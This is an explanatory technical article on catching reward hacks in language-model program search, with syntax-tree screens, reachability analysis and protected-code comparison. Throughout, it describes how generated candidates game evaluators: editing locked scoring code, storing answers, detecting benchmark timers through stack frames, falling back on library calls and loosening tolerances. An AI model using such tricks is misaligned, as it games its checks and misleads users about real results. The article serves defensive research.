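# Detecting reward hacking in program search with static and dynamic checks

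## How program search works and how a candidate can cheat

Program search is an automated method for finding computer programs that do well on a chosen measure. A language model proposes programs, called candidates. A fixed piece of code, called the evaluator, runs each candidate and returns a score, and the model bases its next proposals on the high scorers. Researchers have used the method to look for dense packings, graphs with extreme properties, faster matrix multiplication and shorter routes for a travelling salesman.

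The search loop rewards whatever the evaluator measures. Sometimes a candidate commits a reward hack, which means it gets a high score by exploiting the evaluator without doing the task the user intended. Anyone who runs a search needs a way to find such candidates before they take over the search. A static check examines a candidate's source code without running it. A dynamic check runs the candidate and examines its behavior, such as its output and running time.

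The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built around its Gemini language models. Open-source imitations include OpenEvolve. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced on July 9 that all Google Cloud customers could now use AlphaEvolve. This wider release matters for reward hacking because the customer must write the evaluator, and Google's introductory tutorial requires no background in evolutionary computation.

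### One round of a search

The tutorial begins with the problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user supplies a seed program that solves the problem badly, with one circle in the middle and two rings around it. Two comment lines in the file mark the evolved block, which is the region that the search may rewrite. The model may propose any packing method there, but it must not edit anything outside the block. That protected code includes the evaluator and its test for overlaps.

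The search then runs in a loop. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) divides a typical round into five stages. First, the system picks a parent from its database of past programs, based on their scores. Second, it assembles a prompt from the parent's source code, a description of the problem and some instructions for improving the program. (By default, AlphaEvolve's prompt includes only the evolved block, but a setting adds the surrounding code, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.) Third, the model returns an edit, which produces the new candidate. Fourth, the evaluator runs the candidate. In the packing problem, the score is the sum of the radii, but if circles overlap or extend outside the square, the evaluator returns minus infinity and a short note on the fault, which the system passes to the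 model for later attempts. Fifth, the system stores the program with its score, and the next round begins.

Early candidates in the tutorial score between 0.8 and 1.0. AlphaEvolve's best-known result on the same problem is 2.635, so the loop can improve greatly on a poor start.

A full search repeats the round hundreds or thousands of times, and few users will read every candidate. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the models, the program database and the component that assembles prompts. The customer is responsible for the evaluator and, in practice, for most of the checks for reward hacks, since these belong in or next to the evaluator.

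### Why selection makes one hack expensive

In program search, the score decides which programs have descendants, so a hack that raises a program's score can spread to later programs. A child starts as a copy of its parent with an edit applied, so it usually inherits both the hack and the score. If a later edit removes the hack, the child's score falls, and the search favours siblings that kept it.

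An honest candidate may also be unable to catch up with one that cheats. The seed program in Google's tutorial returns its own sum of radii along with the circles. If an evaluator copied this sum without recomputing it, it would accept any number. The sum of the radii of 26 real circles in a unit square has a maximum, so no honest candidate could beat a false score above it.

According to Ishibashi and colleagues, a single hack then dominates the choice of parents, its strategy spreads through the population, and the rest of the search becomes nearly meaningless. The usual safeguard against early convergence is to divide the population into islands, separate pools of programs that evolve in parallel, but this gives limited protection. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve both use islands and occasionally copy the top scorers from one to another, so a hack is among the first programs to be copied.

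*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which parts of a text a language model keeps in its short-term memory, the KV cache. In one run, the top program at iteration 1073 was sound. At iteration 1264, the researchers found that a reward hack had replaced it and that the search had not kept the earlier program. They reported the program from iteration 1073 as their result and discarded the later one. They also conceded that, with only one run, they could not distinguish a robust improvement from a lucky lineage.

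### What a hack can exploit

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI systems that reach impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup, without solving the problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, adds that the models showed awareness that users did not want this. That awareness hardly matters for screening candidates, because the code and the score are the same whether the model wrote the hack knowingly or stumbled on it. A useful definition of reward hacking for program search is therefore based on the candidate program, not the model's motives.

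Program search had this problem before language models. Around 2009, the GenProg system began a line of work that used evolutionary search to repair bugs and accepted any patch that passed the program's tests. In 2015, Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined the published patches and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting functionality. These patches removed the code that had failed a test, and no test covered what that code used to do.

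*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Center for AI Safety benchmark, gives agents tasks with planted chances to cheat. Overall cheating rates among current models ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. In program search itself, Ishibashi and colleagues saw more hacks from more capable models.

What a hack exploits largely determines which check can find it. The most familiar hacks exploit the test answers. A crude candidate stores the expected output for each test input and prints it, while a subtler one stores facts about the test set. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports on searches that evolve the code which directs a language model through security repairs. Several evolved candidates contained hard-coded assumptions about the bugs typical of the search tasks. One treated every task as an out-of-bounds memory read reached through the same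 text-decoding branch. Another assumed an out-of-bounds write and contained a sequence of fixes for it. Assumptions like these raise the score on the search tasks but don't help with a different bug.

A candidate can also alter the evaluator's code, or other protected code on which the score depends. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, lets its agents easily edit the test files. In the KV cache project, the hack at iteration 1264 was in locked code. OpenEvolve marks the block to be evolved but does not enforce the markers when it applies a model's edit, so a child program could change lines outside the block. The risk is greater when the search uses coding agents with file system access instead of single model calls, because such an agent can inspect the evaluator as well as rewrite it.

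A candidate can exploit the clock whenever time affects the score. If the evaluator rewards speed, a candidate that can interfere with the timer can lower its measured time without running any faster. If every candidate has a fixed time budget, one that keeps running past its limit gains an unfair advantage. A counter can also serve as a clock. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve to look for a ranking function, a quantity that should fall as a geometric procedure gradually simplifies a badly behaved shape. In the first few runs, candidates exploited signals that change with time, such as the number of certain components (exceptional divisors) that the procedure had created so far. Because this number grows as the procedure advances, a function built on it can fall as required without measuring anything about the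 shape.

A candidate can also cheat with less effort by submitting random answers. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes how a model was trained for machine-learning engineering. On difficult tasks, the model would randomly shuffle the sample submission that came with the task and hand it in. One such attempt is unlikely to score well, but a program search can make thousands and keep the best. If the scores vary only by luck and follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 attempts will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which can be mistaken for a real improvement.

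The last target is an error in the scoring rule. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) includes a search for a better way to balance the load among "experts", the sub-networks that share the work in some language models. The model achieved high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. A candidate can exploit such an error without tampering with anything, because the evaluator can run exactly as written and still measure something other than what the researchers wanted.

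These categories overlap. The hack in the KV cache project's locked code depended on both unenforced markers and an evaluator that didn't check a basic property of the output. Fixing either problem might have stopped it.

### Searching for an object and searching for an algorithm

Storing the answer in a program is sometimes legitimate. In the circle problem, the user wants 26 positions and 26 radii. A candidate that prints a stored packing provides exactly that, and the evaluator can confirm with elementary geometry that the circles fit, regardless of where the numbers came from.

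In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in what they call search mode. Each candidate in this mode is a search procedure that receives the best construction found so far and tries to improve on it within a fixed time, say 100 seconds. Mathematicians can study the construction it produces even if the procedure is ugly or impossible to interpret.

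The results are therefore reliable only if the scorer is sound. The same project reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup. One source of loopholes was a verifier that replaced a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete approximation, so an object could pass the verifier without meeting the original condition.

In a search for an algorithm, a stored answer is a reward hack, because the user asked for a method. The second experiment in Google's tutorial evolves a function that takes a table of distances between cities and returns a tour. The evaluator averages the tour lengths over five fixed maps, so a candidate with five excellent tours stored inside it would score very well and be useless on a sixth map. For such problems, Georgiev and colleagues have a second mode, called generalizer mode, in which a candidate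 must solve the problem for any size *n* and the score covers a range of sizes. This makes storing answers harder, though any list of tested sizes is finite.

*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) uses both kinds of search, one for objects and one for an algorithm. The objects are gadgets, small structures that serve as building blocks in proofs that a problem is hard to solve even approximately. Some gadgets took exponential time to verify, so the team also had AlphaEvolve evolve a faster verifier, which sped up verification of one final gadget by a factor of 10,000. The theorems do not depend on this verifier, because a slow brute-force program checked the final gadgets against every constraint. The fast verifier had passed its own correctness checks, but it might have been right only on the synthetic gadgets in those checks, so people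 had to read the code.

Bérczi's ranking functions show that it can be hard to tell a stored answer from an overfitted method. One had no violations on a benchmark of 71 singularities. He then found a counterexample to a conjecture about its structure, enlarged the benchmark to 100 harder cases and ran the search again. It would be odd to call the earlier function a reward hack, since it broke no rule and attempted the task. But its perfect score on a finite list was misleadingly good, and a stored answer can pass a benchmark in the same way.

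### Google's five techniques

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page in the AlphaEvolve developer documentation, recommends five general techniques. One works on the syntax tree, the tree of statements and expressions that a parser builds from source code.

| Technique | Type | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Search the syntax tree for forbidden operations | Static check | Access to the evaluator's code and its surroundings |
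| Confirm that code outside the evolved block is unchanged | Static check | Edits to the evaluator's code |
| Run the evolved function twice on the same input and compare outputs | Dynamic check | Randomness |
| Flag a candidate that finishes in microseconds | Dynamic check | Stored answers |
| Keep the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see | Precaution | Hacks that depend on knowing the scoring code |

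The list of forbidden operations contains seven Python names, which cover actions such as accessing the operating system, inspecting running code and executing text as code. A candidate that uses any of them gets no score. The comparison of protected code is the check most relevant to the KV cache case, where the hack was outside the evolved block.

Two of the techniques can reject honest candidates when the search is for an object. A rule against suspicious speed would reject a candidate that prints a finished packing in microseconds, which is legitimate in this kind of search. Requiring identical outputs can also reject honest methods that use random numbers, unless the evaluator fixes the seed. Google's packing program takes the seed as an input, so its outputs can be compared fairly.

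Hiding the scoring logic is a precaution taken before any candidate exists, so it is neither a static nor a dynamic check. It can conflict with the same company's API reference, which highly recommends showing the model the code around the evolved block when the problem needs complex structural reasoning. If the scorer is in the same file, a user who follows that advice may show it to the model too, which is presumably why the technique uses a separate file.

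None of the five measures directly addresses the clock or an error in the scoring rule. Google Cloud has separate advice for scoring errors, mostly about adjusting weights and penalties and validating the winners on held-out data. The page doesn't report how many hacks any of these measures catches.

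## Screening the syntax tree for forbidden operations

A screen for forbidden operations searches a candidate's source code for operations the task should never need and rejects the candidate if it finds one. The screen comes before the evaluator, so a rejected candidate never runs. Google Cloud lists this check first among its techniques but describes it in only one line. Teams that use language models to write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs) have published fuller versions.

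### From source code to a tree

Python converts source code into a syntax tree in two steps. A tokenizer splits the text into names, numbers, strings and symbols, and drops the comments. A parser then groups these pieces according to Python's grammar. The line `score = total / n` becomes an assignment with two branches: the name `score`, and a division with the names `total` and `n` below it. The standard library's `ast` module builds this tree from any valid source text without running it.

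A checker walks the tree from the root, visiting every node once. Each node has a type, and a basic screen needs only three of them. An import brings a module, a file of ready-made code, into the program. A call runs a function. An attribute access, written as a dot followed by a name, picks one item out of a module or other object. The expression `os.getcwd()`, which returns the current folder, is a call whose function part is an attribute access with the name `os` on the left. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and a program of a few hundred lines takes milliseconds.

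Renaming complicates the walk. The line `import inspect as helper` makes everything in Python's `inspect` module available under the name `helper`. The checker therefore keeps a table that links each local name to its original, and it translates names through the table before comparing them with the list. This step is called alias resolution. The whole procedure is short:

```
screen(source, forbidden):
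    tree = parse(source)
    if parsing failed:
        return REJECT, "invalid code"

    aliases  = empty table        # local name -> original name
    findings = empty set

    for each import in tree:
        for each item it brings in:
            original = full name of the item
            aliases[local name of the item] = original
            if matches(original, forbidden):
                add (line number, original) to findings

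    for each node in tree:
        if node is a call:
            name = resolve(function part of node, aliases)
        else if node is an attribute access:
            name = resolve(node, aliases)
        else:
            continue
        if matches(name, forbidden):
            add (line number, name) to findings

    if findings is empty:
        return PASS
    return REJECT, findings

resolve(node, aliases):
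    if node is a plain name:
        return its original from aliases, or the name itself
    if node is an attribute access:
        return resolve(left side of node, aliases) + "." + attribute
    return "unknown"
```

An entry on the list matches its own name and any longer name that continues with a dot, so `inspect` also covers `inspect.currentframe`.

In program search, the checker should parse the whole file but report only what it finds inside the evolved block. The protected code may import `os` under another name, and the evolved block can then use that name without its own import. If the checker built its table of imported names from the block alone, it could not trace that name back to `os`. The protected code's legitimate use of `os` should not count against the candidate.

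The procedure above can also miss a call to a forbidden built-in function if the program first assigns the function to another name, because it checks names only where a call or a dot follows them and its table records only imports. A stricter checker rejects any mention of a forbidden name, but it also rejects harmless uses, such as a variable called `sys` that holds a system of equations.

### A worked example

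The candidate below is for the tour problem in Google's tutorial. It builds a tour by always going to the nearest unvisited city.

```python
 1  import inspect as helper
 2
 3  # An earlier version used eval() here, which was slow.
 4  def make_tour(dist):
 5      label = "nearest city first, no exec"
 6      frame = helper.currentframe()
 7      left, tour = set(range(1, len(dist))), [0]
 8      while left:
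 9          city = min(left, key=lambda c: dist[tour[-1]][c])
10          left.remove(city)
11          tour.append(city)
12      return tour
```

Suppose the forbidden list is Google's: `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`. The import on line 1 adds the pair `helper` and `inspect` to the table and produces a finding. Of the seven calls in the tree, only the one on line 6 matches the list, because it resolves to `inspect.currentframe`. The other six are `set`, `range`, `len`, `min`, `left.remove` and `tour.append`. The comment on line 3 is not in the tree, and the text on line 5 appears only as a string. The screen rejects the candidate for lines 1 and 6.

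A plain text search does worse. It matches `eval` on line 3 and `exec` on line 5, though neither line can run anything. If the list names particular functions, a search for `inspect.currentframe` finds nothing because line 6 uses the new name. A search for `inspect` does find line 1, so text matching can work when the list bans whole modules. Short names also match inside longer words, such as `os` in `cost` and `closest`, or `eval` in `retrieval`. Matching whole words fixes this but still flags names in comments and strings.

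Some screens use text matching anyway. KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write GPU code, has an experimental static checker that searches candidates for text patterns. Its maintainers plan to add syntax tree checks later. This order is reasonable, since text patterns take minutes to write.

The example also shows that a screen can flag access to a dangerous facility even when the candidate does not misuse it. Line 6 fetches a stack frame, Python's record of a running function, which holds the function's variables and a link to its caller. The candidate never uses this frame, and its tour is legitimate.

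### Why the seven names are on Google's list

Google Cloud does not explain its list, but what each name does in Python suggests a reason.

| Name | What it does | Risk to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| `sys` | Exposes the state of the Python interpreter, including loaded modules and stack frames | A candidate could swap a module that the evaluator uses |
| `os` | Works with files, environment variables and other processes | A candidate could read the expected answers or change the tests |
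| `inspect` | Retrieves source code and stack frames from a running program | A candidate could read the scoring code or the evaluator's variables |
| `eval` | Evaluates a string as an expression | The string can contain an operation that the tree does not show |
| `exec` | Runs a string as a series of statements | The same, and the statements can redefine functions |
| `getattr` | Fetches an attribute by a name held in a string | The program can assemble the name while it runs |
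| `setattr` | Changes an attribute by a name held in a string | A candidate could replace a scoring function or a timer |

The list includes `sys`, `os` and `inspect` because they give a candidate access to things outside the task. It includes `eval`, `exec` and `getattr` largely to protect the screen, since a candidate could use them to reach those modules without the modules' names appearing in the tree.

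The list is incomplete. Python's built-in `open` function reads files without `os`, and an ordinary assignment to an attribute has the same effect as `setattr`. A fuller screen would check for both, along with functions that import a module by a name held in a string. The list also forbids legitimate uses, such as counting the available processors with `os`, allowing deeper recursion with `sys` and reading an optional setting with `getattr`.

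### Denylists and allowlists

Google's list is a denylist, which names what a candidate may not use and permits everything else. It misses any dangerous operation its author forgot. Python's standard library has hundreds of modules, and several give access to stack frames or other live objects. Two of these, `traceback` and `gc`, are not on Google's list.

An allowlist specifies what a candidate may use and rejects everything else, so an operation that nobody thought about is forbidden by default. But it still misses hacks made entirely of permitted operations, and allowing a whole module may permit more than intended. For example, the numerical library numpy can read files from disk as well as do arithmetic. Listing individual functions is safer.

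An allowlist is awkward to apply to methods, the functions that belong to an object. In the worked example, `left.remove(city)` removes an item from a set, but the syntax tree does not record that `left` is a set. If `left` were another kind of object, the same call could do something else. An allowlist must either permit `remove` on every object or infer the type of `left`, which is a much harder analysis.

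Allowlists also reject more legitimate code than denylists do, which can defeat the purpose of program search, since the user runs it to find methods they have not thought of. In the circle-packing problem, once the centers are fixed, choosing the best radii is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that the scientific library scipy can solve. A denylist would let a candidate use scipy for this, but an allowlist based on the seed program's imports might reject it, and the user would lose a good candidate without noticing. One compromise is to use an allowlist for imports and a denylist for built-in functions and attributes. An allowlist is practical for imports because a program has few of them and a person can review each request for a new one.

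Researchers in program repair also had to choose between forbidding certain edits and allowing only approved ones. After Qi and colleagues found that most published patches simply deleted functionality, Tan, Yoshida, Prasad and Roychoudhury proposed "anti-patterns" in 2016, which are edits that a repair tool may not make, such as deleting a control statement or adding an early exit. They are in effect a denylist of changes instead of operations. The team argued that restricting the tool to templates taken from human patches would narrow the search too much. When they added the anti-patterns to the repair tools GenProg and SPR, the patches deleted less functionality.

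A denylist needs regular additions. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes a way to supply them in public GPU programming competitions, where entrants can read the evaluation code. Experts write the first static rules. An LLM judge, a language model that reads a candidate and decides whether it is a reward hack, looks for hacks the rules miss. Its high-confidence findings become new static rules, which take little compute to run and are easy for a person to audit.

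### Code that inspects its caller

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most carefully specified screens. The benchmark has 498 tasks in which an agent must speed up part of a real Python library, such as numpy or pandas, without breaking the library's tests. Some of the agents' patches made the code faster only while the benchmark was timing it. The patched code searched the stack frames for Python's timing module or a function with the benchmark's usual name, and took a shortcut if it found either.

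The screen is based on the principle that a genuine speedup never depends on what called the code. Ma and colleagues do allow patches that adapt to the input's size or data type, since human experts often optimize this way. The procedure has four steps.

1. Read the patch and record the numbers of the lines it adds to each file.
2. Set aside any new file that no other file in the patch imports. Agents often leave behind scratch scripts for debugging, and these do not affect the library.
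3. Parse every remaining file as it stands after the patch, resolve the import aliases and collect all uses of forbidden operations.
4. Discard the uses on lines that the patch did not add. If any remain, reject the patch.

The denylist in step 3 contains 17 functions from four modules: eight from `inspect`, four from `traceback`, three from `sys` and two from `gc`. It is much narrower than Google's ban on all of `sys` and `inspect`, so legitimate code can still use the rest of both modules. The checker also looks for imports that give the module's name as a string. Finally, it flags four attributes that expose a stack frame or lead from one frame to another. Because the checker cannot always determine an object's type, it flags these attributes on any object, which Ma and colleagues call a conservative heuristic.

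Step 4 exists because many mature libraries already inspect the stack for legitimate reasons, and an agent should not fail for code it did not write. The drawback is that a patch may use introspection code already in the library. In program search, the equivalent of step 4 is to report only findings inside the evolved block.

A rejected patch counts as incorrect, as if it had failed the library's tests. The benchmark normally divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, but it treats a rejected patch as having no speedup. If the expert made the code five times faster, a rejected patch scores 0.2, the same as an empty patch.

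Ma and colleagues checked that the screen rejects the hacks they had already identified and accepts the experts' patches. The hacks are a weak test of recall because they designed the screen with those hacks in mind. The experts' patches are a better test for false alarms, and the screen did well on them. Only one patch uses stack frames, which it needs because it optimizes a pandas function that examines the stack. The description of the screen mentions a pragma, a special comment that suppresses a finding, which may be how this patch passed.

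### Making the candidate do its own work

Screens for GPU code address a different hack. In KernelBench, the model receives a program written with PyTorch, a library of ready-made neural-network operations, and must replace those operations with its own faster kernels, which are small programs that run on a GPU. The evaluator compares the outputs and measures the speedup, so a candidate can pass the correctness test by calling PyTorch again. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, opens with a list of the most common reward hacks and a guide to checking whether a claimed speedup is plausible.

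*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) trained a model on these tasks by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup, so a copy of the PyTorch program, with a speedup of 1, would score 1.3. A genuine attempt with a bug scored zero. The training compared each attempt with others on the same task. If one attempt in a group of 16 is a copy and the other 15 fail, the copy scores nearly four standard deviations above the group's average, and the training reinforces it strongly.

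Early experiments with a small model produced three versions of this hack: candidates copied the PyTorch code, wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch after an error, or inherited the whole reference program and added nothing. A stronger model cheated less crudely, writing kernels for the simple operations and leaving the computationally intensive one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch.

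Baronio and colleagues responded with rules that give a candidate zero reward if it contains any of the following:

- PyTorch's neural-network modules, `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`
- the keywords `try` or `except`, which handle errors
- the keyword `pass`, which does nothing and can fill an otherwise empty definition

These rules are easy to enforce, but as worded they are too broad. The instructions to the model permit some parts of `torch.nn`, including the containers that hold a network's parameters. Baronio and colleagues highlight a kernel that ran 1.93 times as fast as the original, and it is built on `torch.nn`. Applied literally, the first rule would give that kernel a score of zero, so the check they used was presumably narrower. The rule against `pass` bans a harmless keyword because it appeared in one hack, but that hack worked by inheriting from the reference program.

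*CodeChecker*, the documentation for another screen for generated kernels, describes a more precise rule that forbids PyTorch's computing functions only inside `forward()`, the method that does the network's calculation. A candidate can still use PyTorch elsewhere to store its weights. The screen also requires the candidate to define and launch a kernel.

### Reachability analysis

A denylist cannot check that a program uses its kernel, because the fault is a missing reference. A file may contain a correct kernel that no other part of the program uses. Reachability analysis finds such cases by following references from the program's entry point.

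Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, analyzed the syntax tree of each candidate program while training OpenAI's GPT-5 for Makora, a company that develops tools for generating kernels. Their analysis first lists all the kernels in the tree, which it recognizes by a marker above the function or by the call that registers it. It then collects every name mentioned in the program's main class. When a name refers to another function or class in the file, the analysis also collects the names in that definition, and it continues until it finds no new ones. The candidate passes if the collected names include at least one kernel, and otherwise receives zero reward.

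A correct kernel earns σ(1 + *s* − 1.8), where *s* is its speedup over the code that PyTorch's own compiler produces and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A candidate that only called ready-made operations would automatically be correct. Without screening, it would earn about 0.55 if it matched the compiler's speed, whereas a genuine attempt with one wrong output would earn nothing.

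Tehrani and colleagues list six types of hack they observed. The last column of this table comes from applying the steps of the analysis to each type.

| Hack | What the candidate does | Does reachability analysis catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the ready-made operation and uses no kernel of its own | Yes |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never uses it | Yes, unless it uses another kernel |
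| Identity kernel | Calls the ready-made operation, then passes the result through a kernel that copies it | No |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zero or multiply by one | No |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores the result | No |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No |

The ghost optimization references a kernel without executing it. The analysis misses this because it collects names from both branches of a condition without working out which branch the program will take, so it counts the kernel as reachable even if the condition always selects the other branch. A profiler would reveal this because it records what actually runs. In the identity, no-op and unused-output hacks, the analysis correctly counts the kernel as reachable, since the kernel does run, but it does nothing useful.

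Tehrani and colleagues use an LLM judge for these hacks. They give GPT-5 each candidate that passes the reachability analysis, along with a description of the known hacks and an extra category for new ones. Running the cheaper reachability analysis first saves money by removing some candidates before GPT-5 reads them.

Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, use a broader screen in a setting closer to program search. Their agents make 50 successive attempts at each KernelBench problem and learn from the scores. Before compiling an attempt, the system inspects it with Python's `ast` module and rejects it on any of five grounds:

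- it contains no kernel written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs
- it leaves all the original operations to PyTorch or a similar library
- it alters the timer, the reference program or the evaluation code
- it modifies the input data
- it starts background work, or moves work to a queue that the timer does not wait for

A list of forbidden names is not enough to enforce some of these rules. For instance, to detect whether a candidate modifies its input, a checker must follow the input through the program, because the candidate may pass it to another function under a new name. Tam and colleagues add safeguards at run time, including one that restores the numerical settings before timing the reference program.

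An attempt that fails the screen can never become the best attempt for its task. In the KV cache project, a reward hack replaced the best legitimate program. A rule like this prevents that whenever the screen detects the hack.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No screen of this kind can be perfect, partly because of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Suppose a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it. Then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

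The tour problem illustrates the proof. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "returns a valid tour for every table of distances". For any program P and input *x*, they could write a candidate that first runs P on *x*, ignores the result, and then builds a tour by the nearest-city method. This candidate returns a valid tour if P stops, and otherwise runs forever. Checking the candidate would therefore determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

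The same construction works for forbidden operations. A candidate with a forbidden operation after its call to P performs that operation only if P stops, so no static check can always tell whether a program will carry out a forbidden operation.

A screen can still work despite the theorem. A checker can always determine whether the word `eval` appears in a syntax tree, because that depends only on the source code. The theorem also allows for a screen that rejects every candidate it cannot clear. Such a screen will reject some legitimate ones, but that may be acceptable when the model can write another in seconds. Finally, the theorem concerns all possible inputs with no time limit, whereas the evaluator can find out whether a candidate returns valid tours for five particular maps within 100 seconds by running it.

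A more basic difficulty is that whether something is a reward hack depends on what the user wanted, so it isn't a mathematical property. Tam and colleagues left eight KernelBench problems out of their study because algebra makes most of the work unnecessary, and the scores would mostly show whether a candidate had found the shortcut. One problem multiplies two matrices and then adds up the results. A candidate can get the same answer for every input by adding up part of the input first and doing a much smaller multiplication. The study's rules allow exact simplifications like this, so a candidate that found one would not be cheating.

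### What a screen misses in practice

Some operations do not appear in the source code because the program chooses them while it runs. The program can build a function's name as a string or read it from input, so a list of forbidden names will not match it. A screen can only forbid the constructs that turn strings into operations, such as `eval`, `exec` and `getattr`. A library the candidate imports can also perform a forbidden operation internally. The candidate's tree then contains a call to a permitted function, and the checker does not examine that function's code.

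Python's syntax tree also doesn't show the operations inside compiled code. Many KernelBench solutions store their CUDA code in a Python string and pass it to a compiler at run time, so Python's parser parses the entire kernel as one string. A checker can match patterns in that string or use a separate CUDA parser. If a candidate loads a precompiled file, there may be no source code to check.

The largest group of missed hacks uses no suspicious operation. A candidate with five stored tours needs only lists and numbers. The load-balancing program that ignored most of its experts used ordinary arithmetic, and so did Bérczi's early ranking functions. A candidate can also return an object that defines equality so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. A screen can look for that trick once its author knows about it, but the code is a normal class with a normal method.

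Three other KernelBench problems that Tam and colleagues excluded are an extreme case. Their correct output is zero, or so close to zero that the test cannot distinguish the two, so a kernel that returns zeros passes. No list of forbidden operations would help, because the fault is in the task.

Despite these objections, a screen is useful alongside other checks. It takes milliseconds, while an evaluation may take minutes, and it leaves fewer hacks for the slower checks to find. For each rejection, it reports a line number and a name that a person can check.

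A screen also helps protect later checks. If a candidate can alter the clock used to measure running time, or the comparison of outputs from repeated runs, those tests may miss the problem. The screen rejects the most direct forms of interference before any code runs, which makes the later results easier to trust. It cannot guarantee them, so the evaluator should still run each candidate in a separate process with no access to the evaluator's files.

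## Checking that protected code is unchanged

The screen for forbidden operations examines the evolved block. A second static check covers the rest of the file and rejects a candidate if any protected code differs from the original. Google Cloud recommends this check, using either a text comparison or a syntax-tree comparison.

The check would have caught the hack that appeared at iteration 1264 of the KV cache project. OpenEvolve's models return an edit as two pieces of text, one to find and one to replace it with. The version used in that project accepted a match anywhere in the file, so nothing blocked the edit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* gives conflicting accounts of the prompt. One appendix says the default prompt never mentioned the markers, while another lists an instruction to modify the marked region. Earlier in the same run, another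 edit outside the marked region had cut a protected data structure from 22 fields to five.

### The procedure

For a program with one evolved block, the check has five steps.

1. Load a trusted copy of the seed program from a location that candidates cannot write to.
2. Find the start and end markers in both files. Reject the candidate unless it has exactly one of each, in the right order.
3. In both files, replace everything between the markers with the same one-line placeholder.
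4. Compare the two results.
5. If they differ, reject the candidate without running it and report the difference.

The placeholder records where the block was. If the checker deleted the block and joined the remaining pieces, a candidate could move the whole block, including its markers, elsewhere in the file without changing the joined text. The block's position can matter because Python runs a file from top to bottom, and a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name.

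Step 2 must work on the text even if step 4 compares syntax trees, because the markers are comments and the parser drops them. The placeholder should be a valid statement with the block's indentation, since a function left without a body will not parse.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides an evaluator into three stages. The check for changes to protected code fits in the first, which examines a candidate's structure before running it. If a candidate fails this stage, the evaluation ends with a large fixed penalty, such as −10¹².

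The KV cache team proposes an earlier check, in which OpenEvolve rejects any edit whose match lies outside the block. They estimate that this takes about ten lines of code, and they would state in the prompt that the system discards such edits. They also expect models with stronger reasoning to respect unenforced markers more often, but this is a guess, because their one attempt with another model failed when it produced malformed edits. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models can also cheat more, so it is safer to enforce the markers for every model.

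### Three ways to compare

Suppose the protected code in the circle-packing problem includes this test for overlaps:

```python
1  # Allow for rounding error.
2  TOLERANCE = 1e-9
3
4  def overlaps(distance, r1, r2):
5      return distance < r1 + r2 - TOLERANCE
```

A candidate arrives with this version:

```python
1  # Allow for small rounding errors.
2  TOLERANCE = 1e-2
3
4  def overlaps(distance, r1, r2):
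5      return distance  <  r1 + r2 - TOLERANCE
```

The new comment and extra spaces don't change how the program behaves, but the new constant lets two circles overlap by 0.01. If the check that circles stay inside the square uses the same constant, every radius in a legitimate packing can grow by about 0.005. With 26 circles, that adds about 0.13 to the score, so the score of AlphaEvolve's best packing would rise from 2.635 to about 2.765 without any improvement in the arrangement.

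A text diff compares the files line by line. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, converts a file into a short fixed-length value. Changing one character changes the value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same value. A syntax-tree comparison parses both files and compares the trees node by node, ignoring line numbers.

| Change | Text difference | Hash | Syntax-tree comparison |
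|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on line 1 | Reports line 1 | Reports a mismatch | Reports nothing |
| Constant on line 2 | Reports line 2 | Reports a mismatch | Reports the changed number |
| Spaces on line 5 | Reports line 5 | Reports a mismatch | Reports nothing |
| All three together | Reports lines 1, 2 and 5 | Reports one mismatch, with no location | Reports only the changed number |

A text diff is usually best for a single short program because it shows every change and its location. Hashes are more useful for large test files or compiled libraries, since the evaluator can store a short value instead of a second copy. Both methods raise a false alarm if some tool converts line endings between Windows and Unix styles, so the checker should convert both files to one style first.

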